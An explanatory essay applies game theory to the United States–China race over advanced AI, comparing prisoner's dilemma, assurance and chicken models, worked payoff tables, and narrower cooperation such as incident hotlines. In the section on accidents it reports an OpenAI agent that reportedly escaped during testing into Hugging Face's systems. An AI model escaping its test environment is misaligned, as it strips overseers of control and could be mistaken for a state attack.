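# Why a Shared Risk of Catastrophe Can Favour Agreement Between Rival States: The Game Theory, the Nuclear Precedent, and the United States and China

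## The games rival states play and the argument for agreement

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists and political scientists have applied it to rival states since the early years of the Cold War. One argument from that work is that when two states are racing to master a technology, and the race could end in disaster for both, each may do better by agreeing with its rival to go slowly than by trying to win. The usual reply is that a state that holds back only lets its rival get there first. The two positions differ over what the governments want and what they expect of each other, and some simple game theory can show where.

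### Players, payoffs and best replies

Suppose two states, State 1 and State 2, are developing the same dangerous technology. Each can either race, which means developing it as fast as possible at the expense of safety, or hold back, which covers any slower or safer course up to a full pause. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice. The states are the players, and their choices combine into four possible outcomes. A player's payoffs are numbers that show how it ranks those outcomes. The ranking reflects everything its government cares about, such as security, wealth, prestige or the survival of its population.

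Officials sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building. It left out the fourth outcome, in which neither side built, which is the outcome an agreement would have aimed for. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

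A best reply is the option that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. A dominant strategy is the best reply to everything the other player might do, so a player who has one does not need to guess the rival's plans. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and a game can have more than one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies these stable outcomes but not which one the friends will reach.

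### Enemies with an interest in common

In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose the two states care only about being ahead. Racing alone is worth +1 to the racer and −1 to the state left behind, and a tie is worth 0 to each, whether both race or both hold back. Racing is then the dominant strategy. More importantly, the states have nothing to negotiate about, because mutual restraint is no better for either of them than a mutual race, and any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other.

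In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that international conflict is seldom pure conflict, which he regarded as a special case that "would arise in a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war". Anything short of extermination leaves some outcomes that both sides want to avoid. He compared war to a strike, which does not succeed by destroying the employer and may succeed best if it never takes place. By winning, he meant gaining by one's own values, not coming out ahead of the adversary. A state can win in this sense by bargaining or by avoiding damage that both sides would suffer.

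Schelling called such a situation a mixed-motive game. The phrase refers to the players' relation to each other, not to any uncertainty about what they want. They are both partners and adversaries, because their interests partly coincide and partly conflict, and he could find no good word for that relation. In a zero-sum game, threats, promises and hints are useless, because each side should ignore anything the other would gain by conveying. In a mixed-motive game, secrecy may still be useful, but each side also needs the other to understand some of its intentions.

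In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was then writing about disarmament. Strachey had always known that enemies might have some interests in common, but he had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. He told Schelling that until he read the book he had not grasped that the two could be parts of one structure. In its background paper for the 2005 economics prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, the Nobel committee credited him with turning attention from zero-sum games to the mixture of conflicting and common interests in almost every decision that involves several people.

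### Three rankings of the same four outcomes

Knowing that a rivalry is a mixed-motive game is not enough to predict how it will end. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) compares three versions of such a game, which differ only in how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the tables below, 4 marks a state's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is State 1's ranking and the second is State 2's.

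In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's best outcome is to race while the other holds back, and its worst is to hold back while the other races.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for State 1 either way, and the same is true for State 2. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation that then worked largely on military strategy. The name comes from Albert Tucker's story about two suspects in separate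 cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

If the states play this game only once, promises alone cannot solve the problem, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise to hold back would still do better by racing. Within a country, the government can step in. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook supplement, applies the same ranking of outcomes to citizens who would each like the others to pay for national defence, and the remedy is taxation. But no authority stands above two great powers to tax or punish them, a condition that Oye and other scholars of international relations call anarchy.

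Exchange the two best outcomes, so that restraint on both sides ranks above racing alone, and the result is an assurance game.

| Assurance game | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State 1 races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state now does best to show restraint too, which gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If its rival races, it still does best to race, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. Neither option is therefore dominant, and mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. An older name for this game is the stag hunt, from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but one who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit and lets the stag escape. Other writers call the game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

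Everyone in an assurance game ranks the same outcome first, but they may still fail to reach it. Jervis notes that a hunter might doubt the others because one of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or may suspect that someone else is unreliable. Voicing the suspicion makes it worse. States also face problems that hunters do not. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years. And many of the measures a state takes to make itself safer leave its neighbours less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title.

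How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 from hunting stag alone. If *p* is the chance that the partner also hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, which beats the certain 3 only when *p* is above three quarters. A state with these payoffs could prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because it was only 70 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

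Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with the ranking of the two worst outcomes swapped, so the worst outcome for each state is that both race.

| Chicken | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state does best to hold back if its rival races (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and to race if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3). In each of the table's two equilibria, one state races and the other gives way. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state would gain by abandoning it. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate the game with the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff edge and the first to turn aside loses. Jervis explains that each player tries to convince the other that it will not back down, so that only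 the other can prevent the crash. Both players fear the crash, and each uses the other's fear to try to make it give way.

A shared danger can therefore change a rivalry in more than one way, depending largely on what triggers the disaster. If disaster follows only when both sides race, the danger makes only that outcome worse, and Jervis points out that making it bad enough turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. If one side racing is enough to cause disaster, the danger also reduces the reward for racing alone, and a large enough reduction produces an assurance game.

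Oye adds two cases in which an agreement would serve no purpose. In harmony, a state would rather hold back alone than race alone, so it needs no treaty. In deadlock, at least one state prefers a race on both sides to restraint on both sides, so a treaty offers no mutual gain. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise their common interest.

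Writers disagree about which game describes the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma over AI that could match human ability at most tasks, and finds an equilibrium in which each side sabotages the other, even though cooperation would bring both the most growth. Katzke and Futerman (2024) hold that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Babic and Wong also see a stag hunt, but in theirs the reward for cooperating is largely commercial gains and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, so their argument would hold even for someone who expected no catastrophe.

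### The argument in five premises

According to the argument for agreement, a common danger can place two rivals in an assurance game and hold them at its better equilibrium. The argument has five premises. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) rely on each of them at some point in their RAND study, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, though they do not list them.

1. A disaster would hit both sides. Abraham and colleagues write this into their model as a shared cost, which both countries pay if either of them develops the technology by the risky route. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the loss of control over an AI system as a cost to its developer and to the rival alike.

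2. Racing makes the disaster likelier, and restraint makes it less likely. The usual reason is that precautions take time, and a state in a hurry skips them. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing runs none.

3. The expected loss exceeds what racing first would gain. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 counts as a loss of 5, and it outweighs a gain of 4. Let *c* stand for the expected cost of the disaster to each side, and *T* for the expected advantage a state gets by racing while the other holds back, before subtracting that cost. The premise is that *c* is greater than *T*.

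4. Both governments believe the first three premises, and each knows that the other does. Governments act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress, whatever the real danger may be. Private conviction is not enough either, since a government that fears disaster but takes its rival for a gambler has reason to race. Game theorists speak of common knowledge when each side knows a thing, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

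5. Each side can see a breach in time to respond. The time between a breach and the moment when the other side can see it and act is the detection lag, and it has to be short compared with the time a cheat would need to build a decisive lead. Jervis argued that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspectors cannot guarantee what a rival will want in future, but they can give warning. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, because a single betrayal then costs little.

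The first two premises mean that a state which races alone endangers itself as well as its rival. Under the third, that danger outweighs the prize, so each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The fourth gives each government reason to expect restraint from the other, in which case its own best reply is also restraint. The fifth limits the damage if that expectation proves wrong, because the state that held back can resume its programme before it falls far behind. Since restraint then serves each side's own interest, the agreement only has to settle which of two equilibria both governments expect and provide the means of checking compliance.

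This reasoning does not require goodwill. Oye describes his subject as "non-altruistic cooperation", and Roussel and colleagues assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position in the world. A government that wants to harm its rival could still hold back if the same harm would reach its own people and it cared more about protecting them than about hurting the rival.

Schelling applied this way of thinking to nuclear weapons and called surprise attack logically equivalent to a problem of discipline between partners. For biological weapons, Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them, as a case in which adversaries moved towards collective restraint because they recognised a common danger. Most recently, Roussel and colleagues applied the reasoning to advanced AI and concluded that a moratorium on superintelligence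 can be in a state's own interest if its government considers losing control harmful enough.

Any of these premises can fail, and the consequences differ. A state that expects to escape the disaster, or thinks its own haste adds nothing to the risk, will not expect holding back to make it safer. If breaches go undetected, a state that agrees to hold back has to trust its rival to do the same. If neither government can tell what the other believes, both may race out of fear even though both would prefer to hold back. If the advantage of racing first is larger than the shared loss, the states are back in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

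## How large a shared loss must be to favour restraint

The third premise is that the expected loss from a disaster exceeds what a state would gain by racing alone. This premise separates the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues built a model of the AI race in which the outcome depends on how that loss compares with that gain.

### A race that happens once

In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to proceed at a baseline pace (hold back) or to speed up and give less priority to reducing risk (race). One country builds AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, its gain from adopting the technology after its rival has built it. If both make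 the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If either country races, both suffer the shared loss *c*.

A state's expected payoff is then:

- 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if both hold back
- *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* if it alone holds back
- (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* if it alone races
- 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* if both race

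Suppose the rival holds back. By racing, a state raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*. Multiplying the two gives the temptation gain:

*T* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Racing also brings the loss *c*, so a state gains on balance from it only if *T* is greater than *c*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater than *T*, it is an assurance game.

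If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, then *T* is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. A state's payoffs for a small and a larger shared loss are as follows.

| What the two states do | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It alone holds back | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| It alone races | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

With *c* = 1, racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or races (5 against 3.4), so both states race. With *c* = 3, holding back is better if the rival holds back (6 against 4.6), but racing is still better if the rival races (3 against 1.4), by the same margin of 1.6 as before. Because the loss falls on both states if either races, a state whose rival races bears it whatever it does. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes.

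The threshold *T* can never exceed half the difference in value between first and second place, which is 4 in this example, because a state that holds back alongside its rival still has an even chance of winning. *T* also falls as second place becomes more valuable, so raising *B* from 2 to 8 cuts it to 0.4. Abraham and colleagues allow that a follower might do better than the leader by benefiting from the leader's efforts. *T* would then be negative, and neither state would have a reason to race.

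Because *c* is an expected cost, it depends on how likely the disaster is as well as how bad it would be. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk, a disaster has to cost a little under 11, slightly more than the value of coming first, to outweigh a *T* of 1.6. If the risk is 1 per cent, it has to cost 160. Two governments could agree about the prize and about how terrible a disaster would be, and still rank the outcomes differently because one of them thought a disaster unlikely.

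Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this among the model's limitations. If, in the example, State 1 puts the shared loss at 3 and State 2 puts it at 1, State 2 will race whatever State 1 does. If State 1 knows this, it will race as well, since racing then gives it a payoff of 3 and holding back gives it 1.4. A race can therefore start when only one government puts the shared loss this low, even though the other would have preferred to avoid it.

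The model also gives speed no value of its own. Leaving *c* aside, two racing states get 6 each, the same as two that hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that rewards speed. Ignoring risk, a player can expect 68 in total if both sides develop unsafely and 59 if both develop safely. This is deadlock, where a treaty offers no mutual gain. Safety on both sides becomes the better outcome only when the maximum risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Likewise, if a government expected faster AI to bring its country new medicines or higher growth whoever won, *c* would have to exceed those benefits as well as *T*.

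### When one state is ahead

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one of them lead, and they describe the contest with four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research progress and GDP. It is 0 when the rivals are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
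- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how far below zero a disaster would leave both states. Unlike *c*, it measures the disaster itself, before anyone multiplies it by a probability.
- Uncertainty, σ, governs how reliably an advantage in capability turns into victory.

Each state either races or pauses, and only a win by racing carries the 15 per cent risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, but researchers give higher odds to broader catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control. A pause in this model is a delay to make the technology safe, and one state eventually wins even if both pause, so the results do not apply directly to a permanent ban.

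When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ = 0.1, that is 50 per cent for equal rivals and 88 per cent for a leader with a gap of 0.2. If one state races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent if the two are equal, and from 12 to 38 per cent if it trails by 0.2.

The appendix derives two thresholds for each state. Write *r* for the 15 per cent risk and *q* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

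*C* > (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*q* − 1

and a state whose rival races will pause anyway if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

Comparing the two states' thresholds produces four cases. In the first, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race. In Trust, the states face an assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the formulas to four settings and shows the values of *C* at which each case holds.

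| Setting | Both race | Trust needed | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | never | above 5.91 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | never | above 2.16 |
| Gap of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

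In the first row, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −*C*. A pause on both sides becomes possible once *C* reaches about 1.6. A government that thought superintelligence might kill its whole population would probably put *C* well above that, and perhaps above 8.86, where it would pause even while its rival raced. The RAND model has no such case. In the model used here, the winner's precautions determine the risk, and a state that pauses against an equal rival that races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely.

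The last row shows that a clear lead can make a joint pause easier to reach than equality does. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from cutting corners and will pause at fairly low values of *C*. The laggard keeps racing at higher values of *C* because racing triples its chance of winning. This matches the finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. Once *C* passes 3.56, the laggard pauses too, and neither state has to trust the other to hold back, because the leader would pause in any event.

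Two of the inputs deserve some caution. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, yet in their equations one of the two states always wins. A higher σ makes luck matter more and haste matter less, which is why the thresholds in the third row are lower. The second input is the 15 per cent risk from racing. If that risk were 5 per cent, the first threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.59 to 2.93.

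### Whether governments see more danger than they did

Roussel and colleagues argue that the value governments put on *C* is rising. They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited today, but conclude that the conditions for one may be closer than people assume.

Their evidence begins with researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In American polls from the same year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 per cent thought it posed risks to humanity. President Biden then signed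 an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is good evidence that concern spread from specialists to the public and then to officials, but weak evidence that any government is close to preferring a pause. The polls used different questions at different times, so they do not establish a trend, and they measured American opinion, while the argument also requires concern in Beijing. A government can open a testing institute and go on racing, because it loses very little ground by doing so. A moratorium also depends on *C* relative to *W*, and the events that made AI look more dangerous also made it look more powerful, which may have raised the perceived value of winning just as much.

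More recent evidence is mixed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and that Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a major speech in July to AI safety. But Xiao also finds that mistrust grew over the same period. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That remark is more relevant to the model than any of the polls, because Trump was weighing safety directly against the lead, and he favoured the lead.

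### Accidents, misuse and war by mistake

Abraham and colleagues combine several dangers in the single number *c*: AI that escapes control, people who use AI to create weapons, and instability between great powers. These dangers have different remedies, which cost different amounts. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from deliberate misuse. It adds a third kind, structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation decision-makers face and pushes even sensible ones towards harmful choices. A war that starts because one government misreads another belongs to this third kind.

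Accidents are the danger most closely tied to racing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Racing states face the same kind of pressure. An agreement to slow down requires each to give up the speed it would use to win, so *T* has its full value, 1.6 in the earlier example.

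Both states could also be targets of third parties, such as terrorists or criminals, who might use AI to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. The remedies include building models that refuse to help with such attacks and sharing information about people who have asked for that help. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Zheng Lefeng explains that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from outsiders, not to constrain either country's AI development. A state that broke such an agreement would therefore gain very little on its rival. Suppose a country that adopts these safeguards alone still has a 49 per cent chance of coming first. Then *T* is 0.01 × 8, or 0.08, a twentieth of what it was for a general slowdown.

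In the same collection, Kyle Chan warns that malicious users will look for whichever country's systems are least restrictive, which he calls "safety arbitrage". One country's lapse can then expose both, much as in the RAND model, where both countries suffer the loss even if only one of them races.

War through misreading could begin with an accident. Xiao points out that an erroneous warning, or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system, could easily look like a deliberate attack, and a government might have little time to find out whether it was one. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If it had entered a Chinese electricity network instead, Beijing might have suspected Washington. The obvious remedy is a hotline between the two governments for reporting such incidents.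 Neither gains by having its own accident mistaken for an attack, so *T* is close to zero.

Counting the dangers separately changes the calculation. Suppose the loss of 3 in the earlier example consists of 1 for accidents, 1.5 for misuse and 0.5 for misreading. These invented figures illustrate how combining the dangers into one number can lead to errors.

| Agreement | Loss it would avert | *T* | Resulting game |
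|---|---|---|---|
| General slowdown | 1 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1.5 | 0.08 | Assurance game |
| Line for reporting incidents | 0.5 | about 0 | Assurance game |

Only the part of the loss that an agreement would avert should count in its favour. The full loss of 3 seemed large enough to support a slowdown, but if slowing down would avert only the accidents, the loss that counts is 1, which is too small. A slowdown would probably also reduce the other two dangers somewhat, so the figure lies between 1 and 3.

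A small *T* also makes it less risky for a state to go first, because in the RAND model *T* is also what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, compared with racing too (5 against 3.4, or 3 against 1.4). A state that adopted safeguards against misuse and then found that its rival had not would be only 0.08 worse off. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

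Even narrow agreements can have large downsides. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on safety may improve a rival's AI or expose secrets, particularly when testing whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. They consider research on verification and on shared protocols a better place to start. Safeguards against misuse would also have larger downsides if they stopped companies from releasing models that anyone can download. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

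War can also start without a misunderstanding. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, which would press the second state to strike before it lost them. An incident line would not relieve that fear. Giving up the ability to find these weapons might, but a state that did so would lose a real military advantage, so *T* would be large again.

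People with experience of such talks mostly prefer narrow topics too. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible subjects for a dialogue between the two governments by feasibility and value. The highest combined scores went to AI-enabled weapons threats such as chemical and biological attacks, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The seven former American officials in the sample were much more pessimistic than the rest. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. Kimmel doubts that China would accept a pause in training, which it might see as a covert attempt to contain it. Root's model gives a compatible result. When he adds the accumulating risks of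 misuse, loss of control and proliferation to his game, they can create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far fits this pattern. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two governments exchange technical practices and leave arms-control-style bargaining aside. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a dialogue that would cover model testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

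A small *T* would explain these choices, but so would governments wanting only an announcement, which Kimmel says is sometimes the case. Neither measure slows the race, so the pressure to cut corners remains.

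## When a larger disaster does not deter a race

In the RAND model, if one state races, its rival will too, however large the shared loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026), by a finance economist, builds a theory of the AI race around this point and concludes that once a race is under way, the prospect of a worse disaster does not slow it. This is a serious objection to the argument for agreement because it starts from the same premise, that a disaster would hit both sides.

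### Why the disaster cancels out

Tan imagines two states that are close to having AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. The technology is safe with probability π, and is then worth *V*. The follower receives a share *S* of that value, and the leader keeps the rest but pays a cost *I* to deploy. If the technology is unsafe, each state suffers a disaster that costs it *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

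- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first if leading is worth more than following. To find where the two are equal, Tan sets one payoff equal to the other. The term (1 − π)*D* is on both sides and cancels, which leaves (1 − *S*)π*V* − *I* = *S*π*V*, or

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

This is the pre-emption threshold, the value of the technology above which a state will rush to deploy it. The threshold does not depend on *D*.

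Tan compares it with the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for its own sake. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the survival threshold:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Suppose that *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0. The pre-emption threshold is then 2, and the survival threshold is 12 if *D* = 10 and 102 if *D* = 100. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. For example, if *V* = 8 and *D* = 10, the leader expects −2 and the follower −5, so leading is better by 3. If *D* = 100, they expect −47 and −50, and leading is still better by 3.

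The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the pre-emption threshold, so it grows from 10 to 100 as *D* rises from 10 to 100. (Tan writes the subtraction the other way round, which would give a negative width, but the conclusion is the same.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. As long as the fear of retaliation restrains both sides, a state that does not strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0. The threshold for striking first then includes *D*, and with the numbers above it is 12 or 102. In Tan's AI race, the follower cannot retaliate and suffers the disaster even if it waits.

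### A state that trusts its own precautions more

The disaster stops cancelling if a state thinks its own system is likelier to be safe than its rival's. Write π₁ for the chance that its own system is safe and π₂ for the rival's. With *S* = 0, leading is then better than following by

π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂)

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, makes a larger disaster a reason to race. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. With *D* = 10, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, and the pre-emption threshold falls from 2 to 0. With *D* = 100, the premium is 10, and the state would hurry to deploy even a technology worth nothing to it. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe that their own system is safer,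 although at least one must be wrong.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that the world survives, would not slow the race. Governments would raise their estimates of *D*, which would make no difference or, if each trusts itself more than its rival, speed them up. But an accident would probably also make governments less confident that their own systems were safe. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the pre-emption threshold would double to 4. A warning shot could therefore delay deployment somewhat even in Tan's model.

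### Sharing the prize

One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the follower a larger share of the benefits. The table shows the effect when *D* = 10 and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Follower's share | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The gap closes when the follower's share reaches (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), which is 5/11 here, or about 45 per cent. Above that share, a state has so little to gain from being first that it deploys only if the technology is worth the risk. With *D* = 100, the required share rises to 49.5 per cent.

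This case for sharing benefits is strong if the split is almost equal and weaker if the share is small. A 20 per cent share slightly widens the gap, because it also reduces what the leader earns from a safe system. But it also raises the pre-emption threshold, so states would wait somewhat longer.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty commitment to redistribute the profits of AGI after someone has built it. The clause would be hard to enforce. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing because the winner dominates everyone else, and a winner that dominant could refuse to pay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but governments would need to trust the clause before AGI existed.

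Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the harm to both states, and Tan concedes that no government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still help, but the two rivals would have to agree on who would hold the money.

### How much a state's own restraint changes the risk

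Tan's result depends on three assumptions: that someone will deploy no matter what this state does, that waiting never lowers the risk, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. The first assumption is also common outside formal models. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that disputes it, summarises the popular argument as: if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse.

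Suppose instead that nobody deploys if both states wait. Let *V* = 8 and *D* = 10, and give each state an even chance of being first if both deploy. One state's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −5 |
| It deploys | −2 | −3.5 |

This is an assurance game, as is every game in the suicide region when *S* = 0. As *D* grows, the region widens, and so does the range of values at which two states could hold each other to an agreement to wait.

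A larger disaster also reduces the trust such an agreement needs. With *D* = 10, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 43 per cent. With *D* = 100, the threshold falls to 3 per cent, because deploying against a rival that would have waited now leaves the state 47 worse off than waiting would, instead of 2. A larger disaster can therefore deter a state that has even a little doubt that its rival will deploy, though not one that is certain.

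Tan recognises that the result depends on timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice that states make before a race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan also accepts that a state would return to the higher threshold and take more care if it could confirm that its rival was far from being able to deploy. He expects this caution to give way to a rush, since a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might hurriedly deploy an unsafe system of its own.

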